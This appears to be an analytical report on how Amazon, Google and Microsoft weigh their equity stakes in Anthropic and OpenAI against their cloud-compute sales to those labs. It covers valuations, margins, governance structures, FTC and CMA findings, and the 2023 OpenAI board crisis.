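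If a hasty release moved $1 billion of profit from Anthropic to OpenAI, an investor with 10 percent of each would neither gain nor lose, so it would have no reason to favour the haste. It would also consider its losses on both stakes if an accident at one lab led governments to restrict both. In this way it would think more like a universal owner.

The actual stakes are too unequal for this to work well, so Amazon and Microsoft each still favour one AI developer over the other, at least as shareholders. The same release would cost Amazon about $128 million, while Microsoft, with 23 percent of OpenAI, would gain close to $230 million.

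### The evidence from airlines

Economists have studied whether companies compete less when they share owners, an arrangement they call common ownership. The best-known study, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, examines American airlines. Large fund managers own shares in most of the big airlines, so they have little to gain when one cuts its fares to win passengers from another.

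The theory behind the study has its own version of *w*, the weight that a company gives to a rival's profit:

*w* = Σ (control × share of the rival) ÷ Σ (control × share of the company).

The sums run over all the company's shareholders. "Control" is each shareholder's influence over the company's decisions, which researchers often measure by votes. Suppose an airline has two shareholders, each with half the votes and half the shares, and one of them also owns half of a rival. The top line is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the bottom line is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the airline should value a dollar of the rival's profit at 50 cents.

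Azar, Schmalz and Tecu combined these weights with the airlines' market shares on each route to measure how concentrated the route was once common ownership was taken into account. Ticket prices rose when this measure rose, and they estimated that common ownership made tickets 3 to 7 percent more expensive on the average route. To test whether ownership was the cause, they used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager. The deal had little to do with airlines, but it left their shares with fewer investors, and fares rose more on the routes where it increased common ownership most.

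The main criticism is that the measure includes market shares. An airline that improves its service may attract more passengers and also charge more, so prices and the measure can move together even if nobody's shareholding changes. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone separated market shares from ownership and control, and found that the link with prices came from market shares alone. The results also depended on how much control the study assigned to shareholders of bankrupt airlines, which mattered because several large airlines went through bankruptcy in those years.

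This criticism considerably weakens the original estimate, although the BlackRock test is harder to dismiss than the simple correlation. Studies of other industries have not settled the matter. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereal makers and found that prices were more consistent with companies maximising only their own profits than with companies also giving weight to their rivals' profits. The evidence is too weak to assume that sharing owners makes hyperscalers or labs give much weight to harm elsewhere.

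It is also unclear how a fund would make an airline raise its fares. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023), by Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz, offers one answer. They found that where rivals share more of their owners, executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance. Managers with weaker incentives compete less hard, without any fund telling them to. There is little sign of this at the hyperscalers, since Jassy and Nadella both receive most of their pay in their own company's stock.

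The theory applies even less directly to the labs. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary vote, so if votes measure control, the theory gives Amazon's interests no weight in Anthropic's decisions. Amazon's stake in OpenAI, however large it becomes, would therefore give Anthropic no reason to compete less aggressively. For the stake to have that effect, Amazon would have to influence Anthropic by some means other than voting.

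Even an investor that could reduce the rivalry might not want to if it also sold compute to both labs. Suppose each lab buys an extra $10 billion of compute to overtake the other, but their efforts cancel out and neither gains any revenue. Together the labs lose $20 billion. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and 1.8 percent of OpenAI, so its share of the loss is about $1.6 billion. If it supplies half the compute at AWS's average margin of 39 percent, it earns $3.9 billion and ends up about $2.3 billion ahead.

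Amazon would gain from this wasted effort if it supplied more than about $4.2 billion of the $20 billion, unless other customers would have paid as much for the same chips. Investing the full $50 billion in OpenAI would raise that threshold only to about $5.3 billion. An index fund with a 1 percent interest in both labs and every hyperscaler would lose more from the labs' losses than it gained from the compute sales. If the hyperscalers supplied all the compute at that margin, the fund's share of their profit would be $78 million and its share of the labs' $20 billion loss would be $200 million, leaving it $122 million worse off.

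## Whether the investors earn more from their shares or from cloud sales

A hyperscaler can gain from a cloud purchase that leaves the lab it has invested in worse off, because its profit on the sale can exceed its share of the lab's loss. But Amazon and Google have far more money at stake in Anthropic's share price than they are likely to earn from its minimum spending commitments. Microsoft's financial interests in OpenAI's shares and in its cloud spending are closer in size.

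### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic position at $238.7 billion in its accounts on 30 September 2026. Convertible notes made up $146.2 billion of this and non-voting preferred shares the other $92.5 billion. Amazon had paid about $18 billion for the whole position. In April, Nolan reported, a company filing had put its value at roughly $74 billion.

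Amazon's holdings come to about 3.48 billion shares if all its notes are treated as shares. This estimate divides each holding by the value per share that Amazon used. Google holds 1.77 billion shares. The table shows the value of both companies' holdings at prices since the listing.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Amazon's position | Google's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing price, 19 November | $83.00 | $289 billion | $147 billion |
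| First day's close | About $97 | $338 billion | $172 billion |
| Low in the following week | $73.85 | $257 billion | $131 billion |
| 30 November | $106.45 | $370 billion | $188 billion |
| 3 December | About $119.68 | $417 billion | $212 billion |

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives the first day's close. *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026) gives the next two prices. The last price is approximate because its source, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026), was published before trading ended that day.

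The banks running the listing also used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the public offering to $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The extra shares slightly reduce the percentages of Anthropic that Amazon and Google own, but not the number of shares they hold.

At AWS's average margin of about 39 percent, Amazon would earn a profit of about $43 billion from Anthropic's minimum spending of $110 billion, or an average of $4.3 billion a year. If Anthropic paid in equal yearly amounts, that profit would be worth about $30 billion today at a discount rate of 7 percent.

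At the end of September, a 10 percent fall in the value of the stake would have cost Amazon $23.9 billion, more than half of the undiscounted $43 billion. At the early December price, the same fall would cost about $42 billion, almost the whole amount. Amazon's position gained about $113 billion between its late November low and the close on 30 November, which is more than Anthropic's entire minimum payment to Amazon, even before subtracting what Amazon spends on chips.

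If Anthropic spent twice the minimum, Amazon would make $86 billion at the same margin, about a fifth of what its stake is now worth. Amazon also collects fees on Anthropic's marketplace sales. At the 2025 rate, total fees on third-quarter sales would come to $1.1 billion, or $4.4 billion a year, but Google and Microsoft receive part of that.

The cloud profit is more dependable than the stake. Anthropic owes the minimum by contract, while Amazon could not sell 3.48 billion shares without pushing the price down. Sean calculated that the contract makes up about 19 percent of the roughly $578 billion that customers have agreed to spend with AWS. Even so, a modest change in Anthropic's prospects affects Amazon more through the shares than through the contract.

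### Two values for the same notes

Amazon is the only holder of Anthropic's convertible notes, yet it valued them at $15.7 billion more than Anthropic did on 30 September. Amazon recorded them as an asset worth $146.2 billion, or $79.44 for each share they could convert into, while Anthropic recorded them as a debt of $130.5 billion, or $70.91 a share.

Anthropic had not yet listed, so both companies had to estimate what its shares were worth. Amazon's estimate took "anticipated securities offerings" into account, and it might have expected a higher listing price than Anthropic did. Accounting rules also require a company to consider its own credit risk when it values its debt, because the debt is worth less if the company might not repay it. Cape Fear Advisors expected some gap between the two estimates for these reasons but found no explanation for its size.

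Credit risk probably explains little of the $15.7 billion gap. Only $6.2 billion of Amazon's original loan had not yet been converted, so the gap would be too large even if Anthropic were certain never to repay it. Nearly all the notes' value comes from the right to receive shares, so the companies most likely disagreed about what the shares were worth. Both estimates turned out to be below the $83 listing price.

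Amazon also valued its preferred shares and its notes differently. It valued the preferred shares at only $56.40 for each ordinary share they could convert into, because it updates that figure only when a new transaction provides a price. At the value it used for the notes, the preferred shares would have been worth about $38 billion more, so the $238.7 billion in its accounts was low even by one of Amazon's own estimates.

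The rising value of the notes also accounts for $94.3 billion of the $104 billion loss that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026. The charge used no cash. The company's debt to Amazon grew on paper because Anthropic's shares had become more valuable, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to whether it can pay its compute bills.

### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google paid about $33 billion for its Anthropic shares, which were worth about $212 billion in early December. Anthropic's minimum cloud payments of about $121.3 billion would give Google a profit of $47 billion if it earned the same margin as AWS, or $24 billion at a margin of 20 percent. A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of Google's shares by $21 billion.

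Cloud sales therefore matter more to Google, relative to its stake, than to Amazon. They would matter even more if Google supplied much of the extra TPU capacity that Anthropic plans to buy for $125 billion to $150 billion. At a 39 percent margin, supplying half of it would earn Google another $24 billion to $29 billion in profit. But Anthropic has not said how much will come from Google.

Alphabet's filings offer only limited help in checking these figures, because in 2026 they refer to "a private company" and never name Anthropic. Percentages calculated by Cape Fear Advisors imply that Alphabet's stakes in all private companies had a total recorded value of roughly $125 billion, so its Anthropic shares cannot have been recorded at more than that. The 1.65 billion shares Google held before the listing would have been worth about $97 billion at the price of Anthropic's previous funding round,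 which is consistent with that limit.

### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

Microsoft's 26.79 percent stake in OpenAI was worth about $228 billion at the February valuation of $852 billion. In November OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At that valuation, Microsoft's stake is worth about $335 billion if it is still 26.79 percent, or around $285 billion if it has fallen to about 23 percent.

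These values are less certain than Amazon's because OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly. The November investors bought less than 1 percent of the company, and nobody knows what price a larger sale would fetch. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, which would give Microsoft's stake a market price.

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is better documented. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026) in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. At the end of June, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, a quarter of the year's revenue from OpenAI. In the next quarter Microsoft recorded another $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11 percent of its total revenue and more than it made from Xbox, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

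The yearly figure includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments, which cost Microsoft almost nothing to earn. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). If OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of all its revenue, the payment for that quarter was about $2 billion. If Microsoft's $10 billion for the quarter included that payment, the other $8 billion was probably mostly cloud sales. The table shows Microsoft's profit on the $8 billion at several assumed margins.

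| Margin on the $8 billion | Cloud profit in the quarter | Profit including the revenue share | A year at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | zero | $2.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 10% | $0.8 billion | $2.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| 20% | $1.6 billion | $3.6 billion | $14.4 billion |
| 39% | $3.1 billion | $5.1 billion | $20.5 billion |

A 10 percent fall in a $285 billion stake would cost Microsoft $28.5 billion. At these rates, Microsoft would need between 17 months and three and a half years to earn that much from OpenAI. Amazon would need almost 10 years to make up for a 10 percent fall in its Anthropic stake with the profit on Anthropic's minimum payments. Microsoft therefore has a much stronger reason than Amazon to think of its lab as a customer.

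Microsoft's published results strengthen that tendency. Its investment in OpenAI added only $207 million to net income in the quarter to September, and Microsoft also reports an adjusted profit that leaves the investment out. But the $10 billion of sales counts in full towards its revenue. About 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). An executive whose pay depends partly on cloud revenue would notice a drop in OpenAI's orders long before a drop in its private valuation.

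Now that Microsoft's return has no cap, its stake in OpenAI is probably worth more than the profit it can expect from OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment, which would be $97.5 billion at a 39 percent margin. In 2019, Amy Hood expected the cloud profit to be worth more than the stake.

### Stakes that are small beside the contract

Amazon has also invested in OpenAI, and Microsoft in Anthropic. In both cases the cloud contract is worth more to the investor than the shares. The table compares all five relationships, using the early December price for Anthropic and the $1.25 trillion valuation for OpenAI. It does not discount future profits.

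| Investor and lab | Value of the stake | Compute contract | Profit at a 20% margin | Profit at a 39% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic | $417 billion | At least $110.0 billion | $22 billion | $43 billion |
| Google in Anthropic | $212 billion | At least about $121.3 billion | $24 billion | $47 billion |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About $285 billion | $250 billion | $50 billion | $98 billion |
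| Amazon in OpenAI | About $22 billion, from its first payment | $138 billion | $28 billion | $54 billion |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | At least $1.4 billion | At least $47.2 billion in the final prospectus, up from $44.9 billion in earlier versions | $9 billion | $18 billion |

Microsoft's stake in Anthropic could be several times larger than the table shows, because Anthropic did not disclose what Microsoft held before the listing. Amazon's stake in OpenAI will grow if Amazon invests the remaining $35 billion it promised.

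The OpenAI contracts are also less certain than Anthropic's. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $248 billion of contracts between Amazon and the two labs, but notes that most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. If OpenAI can cancel early, Amazon's expected profit from the contracts is lower.

Amazon therefore has different priorities for the two labs. A fall in Anthropic's value would hurt Amazon badly even if Anthropic made every compute payment on time. Amazon would do well from OpenAI if OpenAI bought all the compute it had promised to buy, even if Amazon's shares in it did worse than expected.

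### A training delay and a new contract

The size of a stake does not determine what an investor wants from a particular decision. Suppose a decision changes the lab's value by Δ*V* and its compute purchases by Δ*C*. In the notation of the earlier payoff formula, an investor with a share *s* of the lab and a cloud margin *m* gains

*s* × Δ*V* + *m* × Δ*C*.

This formula does not include Amazon's $417 billion. Amazon gains from any decision that increases Anthropic's compute purchases without changing Anthropic's value, regardless of the size of Amazon's stake. The cloud margin is irrelevant when a decision changes only Anthropic's value.

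A training delay is mostly a decision of the latter kind. If Anthropic postponed training its next model and all its future profits arrived eight weeks late as a result, its shares should lose about 1 percent of their value at a discount rate of 7 percent. Amazon would lose $4.2 billion and Google $2.1 billion, but neither would lose any of the minimum payments.

If Anthropic was spending more than the minimum, the delay might also reduce Amazon's cloud sales. But those sales would have to fall by about $10.7 billion, almost a year's worth of the minimum, before the lost profit on them matched the loss on the shares. A minimum commitment removes most of the supplier's extra loss in the earlier three-month example, so Amazon should judge a short delay much as Anthropic's other shareholders do.

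Those shareholders may dislike delays too, especially if a competitor could take Anthropic's customers for good, but they could also welcome a delay that made a disastrous accident less likely. On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run, its shares rose 15.9 percent and Amazon's position gained about $51 billion. The shares were recovering from a wider fall in technology stocks, and Anthropic was about to join an index of large companies, so the rise does not show that investors approved of the delay. Any loss from the delay was too small to distinguish from these other effects.

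A new compute contract affects Amazon quite differently from the delay. The table compares the delay with a hypothetical agreement by Anthropic to buy an extra $10 billion of compute from Amazon, using the 23.6 percent share that includes Amazon's unconverted notes.

| Decision | Effect through Amazon's shares | Effect through cloud sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay that lowers Anthropic's value by 1% | −$4.2 billion | zero | −$4.2 billion |
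| $10 billion contract worth what it costs Anthropic | zero | +$3.9 billion | +$3.9 billion |
| $10 billion contract worth $8 billion to Anthropic | −$0.5 billion | +$3.9 billion | +$3.4 billion |

Amazon would support both contracts. The conflict between an investor that also sells computing capacity to the lab and the lab's other owners is therefore greatest when the lab decides how much capacity to order, often years before it decides when to train or release a model.

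A large contract signed today may make future delays harder for Anthropic to afford. A long pause, or a series of short ones, would reduce the capacity Anthropic wanted in its next contract, so Amazon would lose future cloud sales as well as share value.

A delay at OpenAI would affect Microsoft in more ways. If OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, each $1 billion of revenue OpenAI loses would cost Microsoft up to $200 million, although later payments could make up for this if the total still reached the cap. Azure sales might also fall, unless OpenAI has to pay for unused capacity.

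An expansion by OpenAI would not necessarily help Azure either. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI more often buys its own chips and servers, while Anthropic relies more on rented capacity. When OpenAI buys its own hardware, Microsoft's only interest is as a shareholder and as a recipient of a share of any extra revenue, so it should be more critical of that spending than of an equally wasteful order for Azure capacity.

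### The undisclosed margin

None of the hyperscalers publishes its profit margin on sales to a lab. Microsoft discloses its revenue from OpenAI but not the cost of providing the service. Rijo found that Anthropic blacked out details, including the price of each group of chips, in the contracts it filed with its prospectus.

AWS's 39 percent margin could overstate or understate its profit on a lab's orders. Costs such as sales staff and product development probably rise very little with each additional order, so the margin on that order could be higher. But labs want the newest chips, which are expensive and lose value quickly, so it could also be lower.

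The higher an investor's margin on cloud sales, the more wasteful spending on compute it would tolerate. The table shows the minimum a lab must get back from each extra dollar of compute for its investor to gain from the sale. A shareholder that doesn't sell compute to the lab would want at least 100 cents.

| Margin on the sale | Amazon, 23.6% of Anthropic | Google, 13.4% of Anthropic | Microsoft, 23% of OpenAI |
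|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79 cents | 63 cents | 78 cents |
| 10% | 58 cents | 25 cents | 57 cents |
| 20% | 15 cents | Nothing | 13 cents |
| 39% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Google would tolerate the most waste because it owns the smallest share of the lab it invested in. But even at a 5 percent margin, Amazon and Microsoft would accept a loss of about 21 or 22 cents on the dollar. In a severe chip shortage, when other customers would pay as much, none of the three would tolerate much waste.

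## How much influence investors without votes have over a lab

An investor that sells compute to a lab may want the lab to order more, but this matters only if the investor can affect the lab's decisions. Neither Amazon nor Google has an ordinary vote at Anthropic, and Microsoft does not control OpenAI. Any influence they have must come mostly from what they supply and could withhold.

### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

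The share classes that Anthropic described in its prospectus largely separate votes from money.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
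| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help it balance profit against its public purpose. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to know about subjects such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. He expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the Trust to run it after that.

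Amazon and Google would not have control even if their shares carried ordinary votes. Together they hold 28 percent of the outstanding shares, which would give them about 14 percent of the general vote, because the founders' single Class F share always counts for more than half.

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI because it can appoint and remove the directors. Microsoft has a larger stake in OpenAI than Amazon or Google has in Anthropic, but that stake does not let it choose OpenAI's board.

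### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over their partnership agreements. It also asked for documents on the reasons for the deals and their effect on product releases, governance and competition. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies sent material until September 2024, and the staff published their findings in January 2025.

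The FTC staff had to protect trade secrets, so they often wrote that "at least one" partnership contained a term without saying which one. Since they studied only three partnerships, some of these terms may exist only between Microsoft and OpenAI.

In at least one partnership, the hyperscaler's executives could consult with the lab or advise it. At least one lab also had to give its hyperscaler advance notice of important decisions. Such rights let an investor object before the lab commits to a decision, but they do not require the lab to agree. The staff found that some hyperscalers had used these rights more than others.

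A board seat can give an investor more influence than a right to be consulted. Reid Hoffman, a technology investor, sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years, until 2023. Microsoft later had a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's non-profit. It gave up that seat in July 2024 but continued to receive information from OpenAI.

The exclusivity terms restricted the labs more directly. In at least one partnership, the lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as recent as those it sold itself, so it could not release a new model to its own customers first. One hyperscaler wrote that it had sought equal treatment on release dates, features, prices, marketing and the pay of the lab's sales staff. Several partnerships also limited what the lab could offer competing cloud companies.

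Hyperscalers also learned a great deal about their partners. One saw its partner's weekly revenue figures, and another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, which a respondent called the main way to pass on technical knowledge. This information strengthens an investor's negotiating position, because the investor can estimate how much compute the lab will need and how much it can afford to pay.

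The FTC (2025) announced that all five commissioners had voted to let the staff publish the study, but two objected to its final part, on how the partnerships might affect competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that part speculation and told readers to "skip Section 5 of the Report, or read it with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He still wanted the agency to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to blunt a competitive threat.

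Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns and added one about speech. She suggested that the agency might later examine whether contracts between cloud companies and labs contain design requirements that restrict what consumers can say or see. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, read the two statements as a sign of closer scrutiny to come.

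Neither commissioner disputed what the staff found in the contracts. The objection applies to predictions, such as the staff's suggestion that hyperscalers might limit other developers' access to compute, and does not weaken the evidence that the consultation and exclusivity terms existed in 2024.

### Why the UK regulator found influence only at OpenAI

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined how much power each investor had in the same three partnerships. British merger law recognises three levels of control. At the lowest level, material influence, an investor can significantly affect a company's commercial policy. At the next, de facto control, an investor can determine that policy without owning a majority of the votes. The highest level is a controlling interest.

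The CMA published its decisions as *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) and *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

| | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | 27 September 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 5 March 2025 |
| Formal rights | Notes convertible into non-voting shares; right to be consulted | Non-voting shares and notes; right to be consulted; no board seat | Limited investor protections; no board seat |
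| Supply of compute | Not exclusive | Not exclusive | Exclusive until January 2025, then partly exclusive |
| Finding | None on influence | No material influence | Material influence since 2019, but not control |

The CMA never decided whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, because the deal was too small for it to review. Anthropic's UK revenue was below £70 million, and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any relevant product or service in the country. Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a new deal of this kind would probably be large enough for the CMA to review.

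In Google's case, the CMA concluded that the investor had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic could buy compute from other companies and sell its models through them, and other investors had the same or similar rights to be consulted. Outsiders can miss an investor's rights for a long time. Google had held its rights under a private letter since October 2022, but the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon.

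Amazon also had the right to hear first about any potential change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. Such a right can discourage other bidders, who may not want to prepare an offer that Amazon can beat. It matters less now that the founders have a majority of the general vote and can refuse any bidder. Investors also often give up such rights when a company goes public.

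OpenAI depended on Microsoft, which was its largest investor, had been its only supplier of compute, and held an exclusive licence to most of its technology. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI and used it to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims.

Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019. This admission carried little risk, because the CMA normally has four months to act on a completed deal. It was far too late to act on influence acquired in 2019, so the CMA could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained control. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, then told the CMA about leverage Microsoft had over five critical inputs. The CMA's conclusion is more persuasive than either company's statements because it also draws on their internal documents.

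The CMA stopped short of finding that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, because OpenAI had sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests. In August 2023, it launched a version of ChatGPT for businesses that competed for Microsoft's customers. It had also found new investors and sources of compute.

Critics suspected that the British government's pressure on regulators to favour economic growth had affected the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The CMA had been collecting evidence for 15 months before it opened the formal inquiry, so its decision one day later is weaker evidence of haste than it seems. But the CMA acknowledged that no clear line separates strong influence from control, so it had room for judgement.

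### What an investor could withhold

The CMA's evidence ends in early 2025, and both labs have since found more suppliers and more money. An investor's power over a lab now depends on how much the lab needs each thing the investor provides and how quickly the lab could replace it.

#### Compute

A hyperscaler cannot easily cut off capacity it has agreed to supply, because that would breach its contract. It has more freedom over capacity the lab has not yet ordered. It can offer less, send the newest chips to other customers first, or raise the price.

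A cloud provider can strongly influence a lab through price alone. FTC staff found that Google publicly offered a discount of about 56 percent on some AI chips to customers who committed to three years. A customer that lost a discount of that size would pay more than twice as much for the same chips.

A supplier that owns part of the lab loses more by carrying out such a threat. If Amazon held back capacity and Anthropic's value fell by 5 percent as a result, Amazon would lose about $21 billion on its stake at the early December share price, or nearly five years of its estimated profit on Anthropic's minimum payments. Microsoft would lose only about $70 million on the Anthropic shares it is known to hold, so the same threat from Microsoft would be more credible, especially if other customers wanted the chips.

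A lab can best limit this influence by buying from several suppliers. Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Google is about 14 percent of its total commitments for computing and infrastructure, compared with about 12 percent for Amazon and 5 percent for Microsoft. These are shares of spending over many years, so Anthropic may depend more heavily on one of them today. It could not quickly replace a large supplier when chips are scarce.

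Switching also takes engineering work. Amazon's software for its AI chips and Nvidia's main software platform each work only with their own maker's chips, so a lab that moves from one kind of chip to the other has to rewrite the code that deals directly with the hardware. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019 and seems to have still been moving 17 months later, although the FTC staff inferred this from a single change to OpenAI's public code. A lab that uses several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, has already done part of this work.

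OpenAI, by contrast, had a single cloud supplier, Microsoft. According to the CMA, Microsoft's control of OpenAI's compute limited how OpenAI could sell its models and kept it from working with some companies that used other clouds. OpenAI renegotiated, and in January 2025 Microsoft agreed to let it obtain some new capacity elsewhere. This made possible Stargate, a project that planned to invest an initial $100 billion in data centres for OpenAI. Microsoft gave up the rest of its exclusivity over the next 15 months.

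#### Money promised at milestones

If Anthropic meets its milestones, neither Amazon nor Google can refuse to pay just because it dislikes one of Anthropic's decisions, although Google can defer some of its money. An investor has more freedom before it signs, when it can choose the milestones or decline to invest.

A target can still influence the lab afterwards. Amazon's milestones reward added compute capacity, so Anthropic has a reason to add it sooner even if Amazon never asks. Suppose a lab would lose $500 million by taking capacity a year early, but doing so would release $5 billion of investment. The lab would take the capacity early if raising the same money elsewhere would cost it more than an extra $500 million. Otherwise, it would raise the money elsewhere and wait.

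Anthropic has been much closer to the first case since its listing, because it holds well over $100 billion and can sell more shares to the public. OpenAI was closer to the second in 2023. The CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to considerably influence OpenAI's commercial policy, but it removed the details from the published decision at the companies' request. OpenAI reduced its dependence on Microsoft in October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion from a group that included the investment firm Thrive Capital and arranged a credit line with several banks.

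#### Distribution

A cloud company could make a lab's models harder to find in its marketplace, charge higher fees, or pay its sales staff more for selling something else. Anthropic is vulnerable to this because the marketplaces bring in about 44 percent of its revenue. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

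The lab could respond by sending customers to another cloud or selling to them directly. If a marketplace that handled half of these sales dropped Claude, and two-thirds of the affected customers bought it some other way, Anthropic would lose about 7 percent of its revenue. The cloud company would also lose its fees and might lose some of the customers.

Anthropic is probably less likely to lose access altogether than to face quiet disadvantages, such as a slow launch in one region or less help from the sales team. These would be harder to prove and respond to. A contract that requires equal treatment can protect a cloud company against a lab that favours its own sales, but it may not protect the lab if the cloud company favours its own models.

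#### Rights to the lab's technology

An investor with a licence to a lab's models can keep using them if their relationship breaks down, so the lab has less to threaten it with. Microsoft has such a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. In 2023 it also had exclusive rights, so it could withhold consent when OpenAI wanted to work with others.

The CMA described a case from early 2023 in which OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its own product using OpenAI's API. The published decision does not establish that Microsoft refused, because the CMA blacked out part of the account. In another case, Apple wanted to put ChatGPT into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content to let OpenAI make the deal.

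OpenAI again responded by renegotiating, and its technology licence to Microsoft is no longer exclusive. Amazon's licence to Anthropic's models was never exclusive and covered their use in Amazon's own services. The published descriptions of Amazon's and Google's rights contain nothing comparable to Microsoft's broad licence from OpenAI.

Even limited access can help an investor become less dependent on its partner. FTC staff found that one hyperscaler called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and that at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. An investor that develops a competitive model can later bargain harder with the lab, because it can offer customers a substitute for the lab's product.

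#### Hiring the lab's staff

A hyperscaler can also hire away a lab's people. In 2024 Microsoft hired the leaders of Inflection, Amazon those of Adept, and Google those of Character.AI, all without buying these smaller AI companies outright. The deals reportedly also licensed the companies' technology. But this threat does not depend on owning shares, since Meta or any other rich company can make the same offers.

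Regulators may treat a large enough move of staff as a takeover. According to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* (2024), the CMA decided that Microsoft had in effect acquired a business from Inflection, mainly because the core team had moved to Microsoft, which also had access to Inflection's technology. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had little business in the UK. If regulators applied the same reasoning to OpenAI or Anthropic, they could open a long investigation, though perhaps only after the staff had left.

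A lab can try to keep its staff with pay, shares and a purpose they believe in, but these protect it better against outside job offers than against a dispute with its own employees. In 2023, OpenAI's board faced a dispute with its staff while they had an outside offer.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a director. Microsoft had by then committed $13 billion to OpenAI, but the board did not consult it, and it got less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. The CMA found that the dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft.

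Microsoft announced on the evening of 19 November that it had hired Altman to lead a new research laboratory. The next day a large majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. On the morning of 21 November Microsoft confirmed publicly that it would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join.

That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had been on the board when it dismissed him, agreed to leave, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers agreed to join. Microsoft obtained its observer seat the following month.

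Microsoft's offer was believable because the company could provide more than salaries. Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights to carry on the work: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". Employees could have found jobs elsewhere, but Microsoft was the only company where they could hope to continue the same work together, with much of the same technology and on the same cloud.

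OpenAI depended on Microsoft for compute, so it could not count on an independent supplier while it rebuilt its staff. If most employees had stayed, the board could have appointed a new chief executive and tried to preserve the relationship with Microsoft. Once most of them threatened to leave, the board still had legal control of OpenAI, but the company might soon have had hardly any staff.

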